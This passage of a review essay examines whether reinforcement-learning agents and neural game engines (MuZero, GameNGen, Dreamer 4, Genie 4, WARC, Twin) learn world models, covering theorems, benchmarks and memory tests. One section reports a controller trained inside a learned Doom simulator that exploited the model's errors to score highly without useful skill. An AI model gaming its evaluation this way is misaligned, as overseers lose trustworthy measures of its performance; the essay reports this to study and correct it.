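The robot's first step shows which alternative it is pursuing. "More than k" is more likely when k is small, and "at most k" is more likely when k is close to m. We raise k until the robot's first step switches from right to left. The switch happens near the median number of openings, so dividing that k by m gives an estimate of p.

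With p = 0.7 and m = 10, the chance of at most 6 openings is 0.35 and the chance of at most 7 is 0.62. A perfect robot therefore switches at k = 7, which gives an estimate of 0.7. A robot with δ = 0.5 can choose the worse bet only if it is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one, so it can switch only at 6, 7 or 8. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole transition function.

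Each press adds two sub-goals, so m presses need a goal of depth 2m + 1. The general error bound is

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.7, δ = 0.1 and a depth of 101, the error is at most 0.068. Reducing this bound tenfold takes a depth of 10,001. Greater depth can also make up for unreliability, since an agent with δ = 0.9 has the same bound of 0.068 at a depth of 901. The bound is weak for rare events. If P = 0.001, the bound for an agent with δ = 0.1 and a depth of 101 is 0.0047, nearly five times the true probability, so the theorem does not guarantee that the agent has learned anything about such an event. If every transition is certain or impossible, as in many games, the bound is zero and the recovered model is exact.

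Short-sighted agents are an exception. If all of an agent's goals concern the next state, it only needs to know which action gives the best chance of success, not how good that chance is. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover anything about the probabilities from such an agent's choices. Their proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects, so every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are. The main theorem also doesn't cover an agent such as DQN, which plans for the future but has only one goal, a high score.

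Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. With goal depths of up to 10, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.171 for the least experienced agents to 0.066 for the most experienced. With depths of up to 600, it fell from 0.155 to 0.031. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption about δ. But the agents planned with an explicit model estimated from their experience, so the experiment shows that the procedure can extract an existing model. It does not test whether a model forms in an agent designed without one.

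### How little the goals demand

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to agents that cannot see the whole state. Random choice makes the recovered model less accurate and requires δ to be below one half, because an agent with δ = 0.5 could toss a coin between the alternatives every time and reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that goals with only two sequences are enough for agents that do not choose at random. The error then shrinks in proportion to log n / n.

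The proof for agents with limited sight shows that these goals demand little of an agent. They have no time limit, and an agent that wanders at random will eventually reach any state, so wandering is an optimal way to pursue them. The agent's only real decision is its first step, when it must judge which total is more likely. For that it needs one transition probability and some arithmetic. Cifuentes adds that the result might not hold if the agent were penalized for taking too long. The goals also refer to the true state of the environment, even if the agent cannot see it. If they referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent might not need the transition probabilities.

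### What an agent has to remember

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, study an agent that must work out from experience which of several environments it is in. One of their two results about its memory applies when two environments require different actions in the same state, and any successful agent is likely to pass through that state. An agent that does nearly as well as possible in both environments must tend to have different memories there, because with the same memory and the same goal it would act the same way in both. The result shows only that the memory distinguishes the environments, not that it contains their transition functions.

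The other result needs a stronger condition, which Yamin and colleagues call value-sufficient memory. Imagine a set of probe goals, each of which tests something about the next state. Memory is value-sufficient if it allows someone to estimate, for every probe goal and every action, the value of taking that action, with an error of at most ε_val. A decoder then exists that recovers the probabilities of the next state from the memory, with an error of at most

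2(ε_val + ε_span),

where ε_span measures how closely the probe goals match the distinctions we want to recover. For instance, a probe goal might pay 1 if the ball is at cell 8 after the next step, and 0 otherwise. The value of an action is then the probability that it takes the ball to cell 8. Anyone who can read off such values for all eleven cells already has the full distribution of the ball's next position. The assumption is thus very close to the conclusion, and success at ordinary goals does not guarantee it.

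Yamin and colleagues tested both results in a small grid called ForkWorld. A corridor leads to a fork, and the agent has to reach the end of either the upper or the lower arm. In some episodes, the "up" and "down" actions are swapped, which the agent can discover only by trying one. A DQN agent without memory succeeded 19 per cent of the time, worse than the 50 per cent it would get by always committing to an arm. An agent that could see its last three steps succeeded 88 per cent of the time, and two recurrent agents, which keep a running memory, succeeded 75 and 78 per cent of the time.

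The researchers then used a linear probe to detect from each agent's memory at the fork whether the actions were swapped. The probe could not do this on the first visit. On later visits, it was right at least 97 per cent of the time for the agents with memory, and no better than chance for DQN. The researchers also trained a small decoder network to predict the next state from the agent's memory and its action. For the recurrent agent that saw only its positions, always guessing the most common next state gave an error of 0.46 at the fork, and the decoder reduced this to 0.17. For DQN, both errors were 0.28. The errors from guessing differ because the agents behave differently at the fork.

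These results fit the theorems, but one bit of memory, recording whether the actions are swapped, is enough to solve the task. The decoder can learn from its own training data what each action does in either case. When Yamin and colleagues gave DQN that bit as an input, the decoder's error at the fork was zero. The agent that could see its last three steps was more successful than either recurrent agent, but its memory helped the decoder less, reducing the error only from 0.47 to 0.33.

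### Transitions without structure

These theorems concern what information an agent must have, not how it stores it. An agent could keep a table with an entry for every state, action and outcome, and use it to work out which alternative is likelier. It would meet the assumptions of Richens and colleagues, and their procedure would recover the table. Their test environment offered little to learn beyond such a table, because they drew its transitions at random, so knowing one transition is almost no help in predicting another. With 100 pairs of states and actions and up to five outcomes for each pair, an accurate agent needs up to 500 separate probabilities.

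The theorem treats states as labels with no parts, so an agent could meet its conditions with a table in which nothing represents a wall, like the one for the ball's world. If the environment is too large for a complete table, the agent could use a table of neighbourhoods or a set of local rules instead.

Richens and colleagues write that their theorem proves a world model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. To find out whether agents plan, researchers have had to look inside networks that play games such as chess and Sokoban. The recovered model may also leave out causes. If two parts of the state change in the same step, almost any set of transition probabilities is consistent with either part influencing the other. An agent can pursue new goals without knowing which is the cause, but an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt shows that it must know this to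 adapt to a wide enough range of changes in the environment. It may therefore need that knowledge to cope with a moved wall.

### When a caricature is enough

If a wide range of goals forces an agent to know the transitions, an agent with a single purpose may get by with much less. The theory of value equivalence makes this precise. Let v be a function that scores each state, for instance by how much reward will follow it. To compare actions, a planner needs the quantity

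r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′),

which is the immediate reward plus the average score of the next state, discounted by a factor γ below 1. A model is value equivalent to the environment, for a given set of policies and scoring functions, if it gives the same result as the environment when we average this quantity over the actions each policy would take. It does not have to predict the right next state. If two states have the same score under every function in the set, the model can predict one in place of the other. Suppose the ball changes colour at every bounce, but colour never affects the score or the player's choices. A model that always predicts a red ball is then value equivalent, although many of its pictures are wrong.

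*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that adding policies and scoring functions shrinks the set of value-equivalent models until only the true transition function is left. With a restricted set of policies and scoring functions, a small model can suffice even if it would be a poor simulator. This is consistent with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, whose agents face a very wide set of goals. How much of the environment an agent has to represent depends on how many different things it must be able to do.

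The main practical example is MuZero, a Google DeepMind system that reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi. One part of MuZero turns what it observes into an internal code. A second predicts the next code and the reward from a code and an action. A third estimates from a code how well the game will go and which moves are promising. MuZero plans by searching through sequences of codes. In training, it simulates a few steps and compares its predictions with the actual rewards, with estimates of the later outcome, and with the moves its search rated highest. Standard training does not require it to reproduce a board or a screen. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) interprets this training as an attempt to learn a value-equivalent model, and proves that a simplified version of MuZero's training error is an upper limit on how far the model departs from one form of value equivalence.

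### What MuZero's model learns

MuZero does not fully reach even this modest target. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole), Lunar Lander and Breakout. They compared the total reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the reward those actions earned in the real game. When the actions followed the agent's own policy, predictions were almost exact for short sequences but got worse for longer ones, even within the 5 or 10 steps that the model simulates in training. Predictions were also worse for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training made large errors when predicting the rewards of better policies that the same agent learned later.

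This matters for planning, because a planner has to judge moves it would not normally make. He and colleagues let MuZero search with and without its learned preferences about which moves to consider, and replaced its usual estimates of later outcomes with rollouts inside the model. Without the preferences, search in the learned model worked to some extent in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. The preferences helped partly by keeping the search among familiar moves, where the model is more accurate. The researchers speculate that MuZero's success comes less from planning new strategies than from the model's richer representation of values and moves.

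*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) examined what the internal codes contain. The researchers trained MuZero together with a decoder that turned its codes back into boards or screens, for 9-by-9 Go, Gomoku (a game of getting five stones in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. This extra training tends to make the codes keep more visual detail, so the decoded pictures may make ordinary MuZero's model look better than it is. Even so, the decoded Breakout screens often lacked the ball, although the agent averaged 359 points in that game. The codes may still have contained the ball, since a decoder can miss objects that cover very few pixels, like this ball or the bullets in Space Invaders.

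Pictures from early in training, which the finished agent no longer encountered, came out worse than recent ones. Errors also grew as the model made new predictions from its earlier ones. In the board games, the simulated positions stayed broadly accurate for a whole game, though single stones blurred after about 20 moves. In the Atari games, accuracy fell sharply beyond five steps, the length of MuZero's simulations in training.

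The Gomoku search also contained impossible positions, because the model continues past the end of a game and allows stones on occupied points. MuZero lost track of the board in these positions, and the decoded boards were blurred. But its estimate of who had won, which its training rewards it for getting right, stayed accurate for about ten moves after the game ended. In one example, the estimate still favoured Black, who had already won, when White completed a row of five.

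Guei and colleagues suggest that MuZero plays well despite these errors because its search averages many estimates, so overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. Larger searches led to stronger play in Go and Gomoku, but in Breakout and Ms. Pacman, where the model was less accurate, scores fell once the search reached thousands of simulations per move.

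## What long play inside neural game engines shows

MuZero's model only has to help it choose good moves. A neural game engine is a simulator that a person or program can play instead of the original game, so its predictions have to stay accurate whatever the player does.

### Training a controller inside the model

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes an early system of this kind with three parts. A vision network compresses each frame into a short code, which is 64 numbers for the game Doom. A recurrent network takes the current code, the action and its own running memory, and predicts the next code. It gives a probability distribution rather than a single answer, because a monster might either fire or wait. The controller, a linear formula with 1,088 adjustable values, turns the code and the running memory into an action.

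The first two parts learned from 10,000 recorded games in which the player acted at random. In the Doom scenario, monsters across a room throw fireballs, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). An average of 750 counts as solving the task. The recurrent network also learned to predict whether the player would die at each step, so it could replace the game during training. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely inside the network's simulation. In the real game, the controller then survived about 1,100 steps on average, compared with 210 for a random player.

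This success did not require an accurate copy of the game. The simulator could not keep track of how many monsters were in the room, but a player can dodge every approaching fireball without knowing the number of monsters.

In early experiments, the controller also learned to exploit errors in the model. It moved in ways that kept the simulated monsters from ever firing in some games, or made fireballs disappear as they formed, which doesn't work in Doom. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that training rewards the controller for high scores in the model, so it can end up in states that the recorded games did not cover, where the model is wrong. The controller also reads the recurrent network's memory, which an ordinary player can't see, so it has more to exploit.

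To fix this, they made the simulator less predictable by raising its temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into each predicted code. The table shows average survival times for controllers trained at different temperatures.

| Temperature | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
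| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the simulated monsters never fired, so the controller got a nearly perfect score without learning anything useful. In the real game, it did slightly worse than random play. Long survival inside a simulator can therefore result from the simulator's errors. MuZero's lower Breakout scores with very large searches may have a similar cause. Transfer to the real game is a better test, although it covers only the parts of the game that the controller's strategy depends on.

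### Doom from three seconds of history

*Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines* (Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues, 2025) describes GameNGen, a model that simulates Doom well enough for people to play it for several minutes. The researchers first trained an agent to play the game and recorded it throughout its training, beginning with random play. They then adapted Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, to generate the next frame from the last 64 frames and actions. They trained it on 70 million examples from the recordings, and it runs at 20 frames a second.

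In training, the network is given real past frames, but during play the past frames are its own output. Without a correction for this difference, the picture deteriorated after 20 to 30 frames even when the player stood still. Valevski and colleagues solved this by adding random noise to the past frames in training and giving the network the noise level as an input. The network learned to produce a clean frame from imperfect ones, which in effect stops small errors from growing. The noise adds no information about Doom, so much of the difference between a rollout that collapses within seconds and one that lasts for minutes comes from learning to clean up images, not from learning more about the game.

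Ten human raters watched short clips of the simulation and the real game side by side and tried to identify the real one. They were right 58 per cent of the time with 1.6-second clips and 60 per cent with 3.2-second clips. Valevski and colleagues also ran 150 comparisons using three-second clips taken after 5 to 10 minutes of play, and the raters were right 50 per cent of the time, which is chance. So the pictures do not get noticeably worse over several minutes. But the raters watched clips instead of playing, and a three-second clip is too short to show whether the simulation is consistent with what happened a minute earlier. The researchers, who knew the simulation's weaknesses, could often identify the real game within a few seconds.

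GameNGen's simulation also diverges from the real game. Given the same actions, the two often separated after a few steps, mostly because small differences in movement speed added up. Like the Seaquest simulators, GameNGen produces a plausible game that usually differs from the real one.

Ten minutes of play at this speed is 12,000 frames, and the network predicts each one from the previous 64, or 3.2 seconds of play. For most frames, it needs less history than that. Valevski and colleagues trained versions with different numbers of past frames and measured pixel accuracy by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). PSNR rose from 20.9 dB with one past frame to 22.0 dB with two, but only to 22.4 dB with 64. The second frame probably helps by revealing velocity, as with the rolling ball.

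Yet the player's ammunition and health stay consistent for minutes because Doom displays both numbers at the bottom of the screen. The network reads them from the previous frames and draws them again, with any change, in the next one, so the screen serves as the simulator's memory. The player's location persists in a similar way, since the network can infer it from the view.

The screen does not show whether the player has already killed the monsters in a room that is now out of sight. Valevski and colleagues suggest that the network guesses from the ammunition and health counts, because low numbers suggest an earlier fight. Such guesses can go badly wrong. If the player shoots repeatedly at nothing, the simulator may create an enemy, because the recorded agent usually fired when enemies were present. Shooting does not create enemies in Doom, so this local rule describes the recorded agent's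 habits rather than the game.

GameNGen also makes errors in places that the recorded agent did not explore. The researchers trained another version on recordings of random play, which seldom gets far from the start of a level, and compared the accuracy of both versions after three seconds of simulation. Near the start, the version trained on the agent's play was only slightly better (20.9 against 20.2 decibels). At intermediate distances the gap was much larger (20.2 against 16.5), and far from the start both did poorly (17.5 against 15.4). Accuracy therefore depends heavily on which places the recordings cover. This is limited evidence that the network memorised the game's mechanics, because it could have learned a general rule for movement and still draw an unvisited room incorrectly, since the rules don't determine what the room looks like.

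### Minecraft and its unlabelled regions

Minecraft is harder to simulate because its world depends on what players have built and dug. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained a simulator called Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of people playing the game. It predicts each frame from the previous 9.6 seconds.

A human player attempted 16 tasks inside Dreamer 4 and several earlier simulators, including digging a pit, riding a boat and building a wall three blocks wide and three high. The player completed 14 of them in Dreamer 4, 5 in the larger version of Oasis and none in Lucid-v1. Oasis handled placing torches and opening a door, but after the player placed a few blocks, it filled the scene with large structures that the player had not built.

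Hafner and colleagues call this "autocompletion" and attribute it to a lack of understanding of the game's mechanics. Here, as with GameNGen's invented enemies, the simulator apparently shows what tended to accompany such actions in the recordings instead of what this action causes. Building a wall exposes the error because each block has to stay where the player put it. Completing a task is therefore better evidence of correct rules than wandering around for the same length of time. But the 16 tasks are ordinary, and the recordings probably contain many similar episodes.

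Another experiment tested whether Dreamer 4 could apply what it learned about the controls in one region of Minecraft to other regions. Most of the game takes place in the Overworld, which has forests, deserts and oceans. Two other regions, the Nether and the End, look very different and contain different blocks and items. The researchers trained a version of Dreamer 4 on video from all three regions but included the players' mouse and keyboard actions only for the Overworld. They then gave it actions in the Nether and the End and compared its predictions with real recordings. On a scale from 0, for a model trained without any actions, to 100, for a model trained with all of them, it scored 76 on PSNR and 80 on SSIM, a measure of similarity in image structure.

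Control of the game therefore largely carries over. A predictor that matched whole frames would do poorly here, since no frame from the Nether came with an action in training. The result suggests that the network represents the effect of an action partly separately from the appearance of the surroundings, which conceptual structure requires, among other things. But the network had trained on video of the Nether, and in an earlier experiment without that video, its predictions there were poor. Each test also covered only 16 frames, or 0.8 seconds. Most of the change on screen in that time probably comes from walking and turning, so the scores are weak evidence about mechanics found only in the new regions.

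Hafner and colleagues also trained an agent inside the model, as Ha and Schmidhuber had done, and tested it in the real game. The agent first learned to imitate human players, and later training penalised it for departing too far from that behaviour. This should have kept it away from states where the model was unreliable. In 1,000 games of an hour each, started in random worlds, it made a stone pickaxe more than 90 per cent of the time and an iron pickaxe 29 per cent of the time, and it found diamonds in 0.7 per cent. Training in the model improved on imitation alone, especially at the hardest stages, so the simulated transitions must have been accurate enough to teach behaviour that worked in Minecraft. Still, Hafner and colleagues call the model "far from a full clone of the game", mainly because its memory is short and items in the player's inventory can change over time.

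### Genie 4

Doom and Minecraft simulators imitate existing games, so researchers can compare their predictions with what the real game does. Google DeepMind's Genie 4, released on 27 October 2026, generates new worlds and lets users change the weather or add characters while they explore. Most of these worlds have no original, which makes it harder to measure whether a prediction is right.

Google DeepMind says the system supports only a few minutes of continuous interaction, and that interactions among several independent characters remain a research problem. It also says visual details and object permanence can drift, more noticeably in longer simulations, after several complex edits, or when the user moves around. Popular AI (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*, collected examples that viewers had found in the launch videos. A square castle tower became round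 within about ten seconds, and a second castle appeared as the camera moved. As Popular AI points out, these informal observations of selected footage do not prove that the system has no internal representation of space.

Genie 4's successes are also hard to attribute to a single learned simulator. According to Popular AI, a separate model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, monitors the frames as they appear, plans the steps of an event and checks whether they have happened. If a complicated sequence unfolds in a sensible order, that order may come from Gemini instead of the network that draws the frames.

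### Returning to the same place

A simple way to look for lasting memory is to move the camera away from a place, bring it back, and compare the two views. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2026) used such a test in *Memorizon* to compare their system of the same name with six others. Each system generated a minute of video from each of the same 20 photographs while the camera followed a prescribed path. A return counted if the camera came back to within 2 metres of an earlier position and 15 degrees of its earlier direction, at least 8 seconds later, after moving well away or turning around.

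"Revisit" is the correlation between the pixels of the two frames. Frames from the same video tend to resemble each other, so "Gain" subtracts the correlation between pairs of frames that are equally far apart in time but show different views. Returns to the starting position are easier for Memorizon because its input always includes the original photograph, so the table shows returns to places the camera first reached later. The last two columns are standard scores for video quality.

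| System | Revisit | Gain | Background consistency | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-World 2.0 | 0.147 | 0.011 | 0.852 | 0.741 |
| DreamX-World 1.0 | 0.109 | 0.009 | 0.868 | 0.684 |
| HY-WorldPlay 1.5 | 0.194 | 0.037 | 0.908 | 0.702 |
| Matrix-Game 3.0 | 0.283 | 0.089 | 0.895 | 0.761 |
| Infinite-World | 0.168 | 0.070 | 0.856 | 0.746 |
| CaR | 0.450 | 0.312 | 0.846 | 0.715 |
| Memorizon | 0.447 | 0.329 | 0.857 | 0.705 |

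Only Memorizon and CaR clearly reproduced a place when the video returned to it. In the other five models, the view on return was little more similar to the earlier view than an unrelated view from the same video was. Yet two of those five scored highest on other measures, HY-WorldPlay on background consistency and Matrix-Game on image quality. The consistency score compares neighbouring frames, so a video can score well even if its scenery gradually turns into something else.

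The camera's route also matters. In 125 of the 173 returns (72 per cent), it retraced its path. Suppose a model turns the view by 80 degrees whenever the player asks for 90. If the player turns left and then right, the errors cancel and the view returns to where it started. After four left turns, however, the view has moved only 320 degrees, 40 short of a full circle. Retraced paths therefore hide consistent errors in a model's geometry. Liao and colleagues use the same fact to defend their comparison. The other systems followed the prescribed path less accurately than Memorizon, but on a retraced path they should still have come back close to the right position, so poor steering cannot explain most of their low scores.

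Memorizon remembers places by storing compressed versions of the frames it has generated. A fixed formula uses the camera's positions to select the six that best cover the coming view. Liao and colleagues tested whether the network used these six frames by changing only them. The Revisit score fell from 0.440 to 0.207 with random frames from the same video, to 0.105 with no stored frames, and to 0.073 with frames from a different video, so the network does rely on the store. The store holds frames from the current session, not transitions memorised from training, but a system can still do well on return tests by looking up old frames. The network also did not have to learn which frames are relevant, because the researchers designed the formula that selects them.

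*SceneMemBench* (Si, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared returns to a view the camera had already shown with returns to the same scene from a different position. In one version of the test, every model started from the same recorded history and generated only the return, so earlier mistakes could not affect the result. New viewpoints were generally harder. Copying an old frame is not enough, because objects appear at different sizes and hide different things behind them. Success from a new viewpoint would suggest that the model represents the layout of the scene in a form it can reuse.

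### Quality, memory and rules

If a player can act freely through a long, convincing session, the simulator cannot be replaying a single recording, ignoring the controls or letting small errors grow without limit. But GameNGen and Dreamer 4 use at most ten seconds of history, so a longer session adds little evidence about memory unless the player returns to something that has been out of sight. It also adds little evidence that the simulator has learned the game's rules if the player keeps doing what the people or agents in the training recordings did.

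Doing well on return tests can conflict with simulating change. A model scores well on an unchanging scene by redrawing it exactly, but a bath that is filling when the camera turns away should be fuller when the camera turns back. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *WorldMemBench*, tested nine systems on both kinds of scene. HY-WorldPlay was best on all seven measures of memory for people, objects and surroundings that should stay the same, but it started only 31.7 per cent of the required events. Memory got worse over repeated returns, so one successful return does not show that a model will keep a place consistent. Zhou and colleagues also scored video quality and steering, and no system came first in all four areas.

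HY-WorldPlay scored well on memory here but poorly in Liao and colleagues' comparison, where Matrix-Game did better. The tests used different camera paths and measures, and Liao and colleagues note that HY-WorldPlay may have scored low partly because it followed the camera path poorly. Because current models often turn or move too far or not far enough, *WorldRoamBench* (2026) compares 3D reconstructions of the scene, made from the video before and after the return, rather than individual frames.

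Testing whether a simulator has learned a game's rules requires situations where the rules and the players' recorded habits lead to different predictions, such as firing at an empty corridor or stopping after three blocks of a wall. A simulator that creates an enemy or finishes the wall has the wrong transition function, even if its images are excellent and it remembers the corridor perfectly. Testing physical accuracy also requires comparing the simulation with measured motion, because a collision can look natural and still be wrong.

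## Predicting game mechanics the model has not seen

The most direct way to test whether a network has learned rules or stored cases is to compare it with a store of cases. Researchers give both the same experience, then compare their predictions on situations it covered and situations it did not. Onoda and colleagues did this with ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games that come without instructions. Each game is a deterministic program that draws a 64-by-64 board of cells in 16 colours. The player presses one of up to five keys or clicks on a cell. Finishing a level leads to a new layout with the same rules.

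### Scoring only the cells that change

The study measures the model's experience in exposures, counting one each time the model observes a game mechanic fire, such as a tile rotating the piece that lands on it. The researchers added code to the games that logs which mechanics fire at every step and which cells each one changes. The resulting test, MechEval, covers 69 mechanics in 20 games and uses 279 recordings of people playing the first two levels.

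MechEval scores each prediction only on the cells that the mechanic changed, because a predictor that copies the last frame gets 98.8 per cent of all cells right. On average, only about 49 of the 4,096 cells change in a step. If a 4-by-4 piece jumps four cells to the right, for example, 32 cells change: the 16 it leaves and the 16 it enters. Copying the last frame then scores zero, and erasing the piece without redrawing it scores 50 per cent. Every mechanic has equal weight in the overall score, so a counter that changes with every move has no more influence than a rarer event. The false-edit rate separately measures the share of unchanged cells that the model wrongly alters.

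### A network and a lookup table on the same games

The network, WARC, first trains on recordings of people playing 16 or 17 games. It then processes a recording of a game it has not seen, predicting each frame before training on it. After every step, it updates all 35 million of its parameters using the ten latest transitions and 20 older ones.

The retrieval baseline has no parameters and stores every transition in the recording so far. To predict a cell, it finds earlier cells that had the same 3-by-3 surroundings under the same type of action, and returns the colour that most often came next. For clicks, the earlier cell must also have been in the same position relative to the click. If nothing matches, the baseline predicts no change. It is in effect a partly filled table from neighbourhoods to next colours, since a complete one for 16 colours would need about 69 billion entries for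 each action.

The table compares these two with three other versions or systems. A mechanic meets the criterion if the model's accuracy on it reaches 80 per cent and stays there until the recordings end.

| Method | Changed cells correct (%) | Mechanics reaching criterion (%) | False edits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WARC | 69.1 | 81.2 | 0.11 |
| WARC without pretraining | 35.0 | 48.8 | 1.15 |
| Retrieval, 3-by-3 blocks | 32.9 | 23.2 | 0.08 |
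| DreamerV3, with updates | 25.9 | 9.2 | 3.07 |
| WARC without updates | 18.4 | 14.5 | 0.11 |

WARC correctly predicted more than twice as many changed cells as the lookup table. The table met the criterion on 16 mechanics, mostly counters and markers that follow some other change on the board. Matching whole boards and copying the most similar earlier transition worked even less well, scoring at most 19.1 per cent.

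WARC needs both pretraining and updates to beat the table clearly. Without pretraining, its accuracy is about the same as the table's, although it masters twice as many mechanics. Without updates, its accuracy depends heavily on resemblance to the pretraining games. Its median accuracy was 32 per cent on the 12 counters that looked like one in a pretraining game, and 2 per cent on the other nine. An experiment with a variant of WARC suggests that variety in pretraining matters more than volume. After pretraining on two recordings from each of 20 games, the variant predicted 34.0 per cent of frames in new games with every cell correct. With a similar amount of data from only four games, it predicted 29.2 per cent.

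Onoda and colleagues tested whether the updates helped only by adapting the network to the general look of a game. For each of 32 mechanics, they left out of training every transition in which that mechanic occurred, while keeping the number of updates the same. Accuracy on those mechanics stayed within about a point of the version without updates, and 43 points below normal WARC. The network therefore learns a mechanic from examples of that mechanic, but this test doesn't show whether it learns the rule or memorises the examples.

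### New places, directions and objects

To separate the two, the researchers let WARC learn from one recording, stopped updating it, and tested it on other recordings of the same game. They used 31 mechanics in which a key or click acts directly on an object, because it is easy to tell what is new about them. A case counts as seen if the training recording contained the same key moving the object between the same two places, or a click on the same object at the same cell. All other cases on the first level count as unseen.

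WARC's accuracy on unseen cases rose with experience, reaching about 80 per cent for keys and 70 per cent for clicks after 10 to 19 exposures. Memorising transitions alone would not have produced this improvement. On the second level, which the first recording had not reached, accuracy for keys was nearly as high as on unseen cases in the first level, but accuracy for clicks was only about 40 per cent.

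Within single recordings, accuracy fell as cases became less familiar. After 5 to 19 exposures, WARC correctly predicted 91.7 per cent of changed cells when a move repeated an earlier one, 86.9 per cent when the same key moved the object from a new position, and 77.3 per cent for the first move in a new direction. Accuracy fell more for clicks, from 72.6 per cent for repeated clicks to 54.6 per cent for a known object clicked at a different cell and 35.6 per cent for a new object. These results are consistent with a network that has learned partly general rules but predicts better when it has seen the exact case before.

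WARC's ability to predict moves in new directions comes partly from the researchers building the symmetry of the game's movements into its training. For every transition, WARC also trains on three rotated copies, with the movement keys relabelled to match, so one move up supplies artificial examples of moves left, right and down. Without the rotated copies, the gap between repeated moves and moves in a new direction grows from 14.5 to 28.0 points. The network can still generalise when its updates use no rotated copies. In one example from the paper, it did so by predicting the first move to the left after a single move up.

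The retrieval baseline never predicts a move in a new direction, because it has no earlier transition under that key. It also did not receive the rotated copies. A table that stored them could predict some of these moves, so the baseline's complete failure is weaker evidence against lookup than it seems.

### Moving through walls

Once WARC has learned how an object moves, it wrongly predicts that the object will move straight through a wall or another object the first time one blocks its way. In these cases, it left unchanged only 58 per cent of the cells that should have stayed the same, compared with 89 per cent for the version without updates. The higher score isn't evidence that this version has learned about walls, because it seldom predicts any movement, and predicting no change would score 100 per cent here.

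No recorded object had passed through a wall, so a predictor that relied on the whole situation would have no reason to make this mistake. The network seems to have learned how the key affects the object without taking the surroundings into account. This is evidence against simple copying, but the rule the network learned is too broad because it does not yet include the condition that walls block movement.

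Blocked moves occur in 12 of the 20 games, so at least three of the pretraining games in every case contained them. Yet the network did not apply what it could have learned there to a new moving object. WARC needed examples from the new game, whereas a model with a reusable part for solid obstacles should only need to recognise the wall. After five or more blocked moves, WARC predicted them as well as the version without updates. Before that, it did worse at new positions, which suggests that it first learned about particular obstacles.

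### A world model written as a program

Rules are hard to read from a network's weights. In *Twin*, Skoutnev, Acharya and colleagues (2026) worked on the same benchmark with a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs code. As the agent plays, it writes a Python program that takes a board and an action and returns the next board. The initial program returns every board unchanged, so all of its rules come from the agent's edits.

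The system keeps a log of every real transition and applies a replay check. If T̂ is the program's transition function, it must satisfy

T̂(s, a) = s′ for every recorded transition (s, a, s′).

The agent cannot make another move in the real game until its program passes. If a move has an unexpected result, that transition goes into the log and the agent has to repair the program. This system completed 179 of the benchmark's 183 public levels.

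A list of the recorded transitions would also pass the replay check. To discourage this, the agent rewrites its program into more general rules between levels. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes an earlier system that also checks a program against past transitions and then simplifies it. Other checks can also accept programs that don't fully capture the rules. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) accepted a program if it ran and met certain declared constraints. Every program written by a small language model passed, but none handled all the branches of the rules correctly.

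To measure generalisation, Skoutnev and colleagues reran each real game to reach up to 100 states the agent had visited. In each state, they tried actions the agent had never taken there and compared the results with the finished program's predictions.

| Test | Cases | Whole board correct (%) | Cells correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded transitions | 11,314 | 99.4 | 99.96 |
| Untried actions in visited states | 20,790 | 70.1 | 99.56 |
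| Cases that cross levels or games | 98 | 16.3 | 90.14 |

The programs therefore contain much more than a list of past transitions, since a list would have no entry for an untried action. But their accuracy drops steeply outside the agent's own experience. The 16.3 per cent figure comes from only 98 cases, so it is less certain than the others.

The programs had done better during play, even though they were still unfinished then. They correctly predicted 79.0 per cent of the state-action pairs that were new to them, probably because the agent chose the actions. Almost 93 per cent of its moves carried out plans that it had already tried in the program, so they were probably moves that the program handled well. Testing a model on its own agent's choices can thus overstate how much the model has learned. MuZero's predictions were similarly better for moves that its agent was likely to make.

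Results also varied widely around the average between games. In tu93, the program reproduced all 219 recorded transitions and predicted 98.8 per cent of untried cases exactly. In wa30, it reproduced 712 of 713 recorded transitions but predicted only 9.9 per cent of untried cases. A program can therefore replay recorded transitions almost perfectly and still mispredict most new actions from familiar states. The agent still finished all nine levels of wa30, in 724 moves, against 1,843 for the human reference. The poor predictions may be due to an orange figure that moves by its own rule. A program could reproduce the figure's recorded path without containing that rule.

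These scores require all 4,096 cells to be right, which can be too strict. In the game cd82, the program got 43 per cent of untried cases wrong, but 90 per cent of its wrong cells lay in an 11-cell stretch of a progress bar. Scoring individual cells is too lenient. Even in wa30, the program got 99.2 per cent of cells right, because most of the board never changes. MechEval avoids both problems by scoring each mechanic on the cells it affects, so an error in the progress bar would not count against a correct rule for movement.

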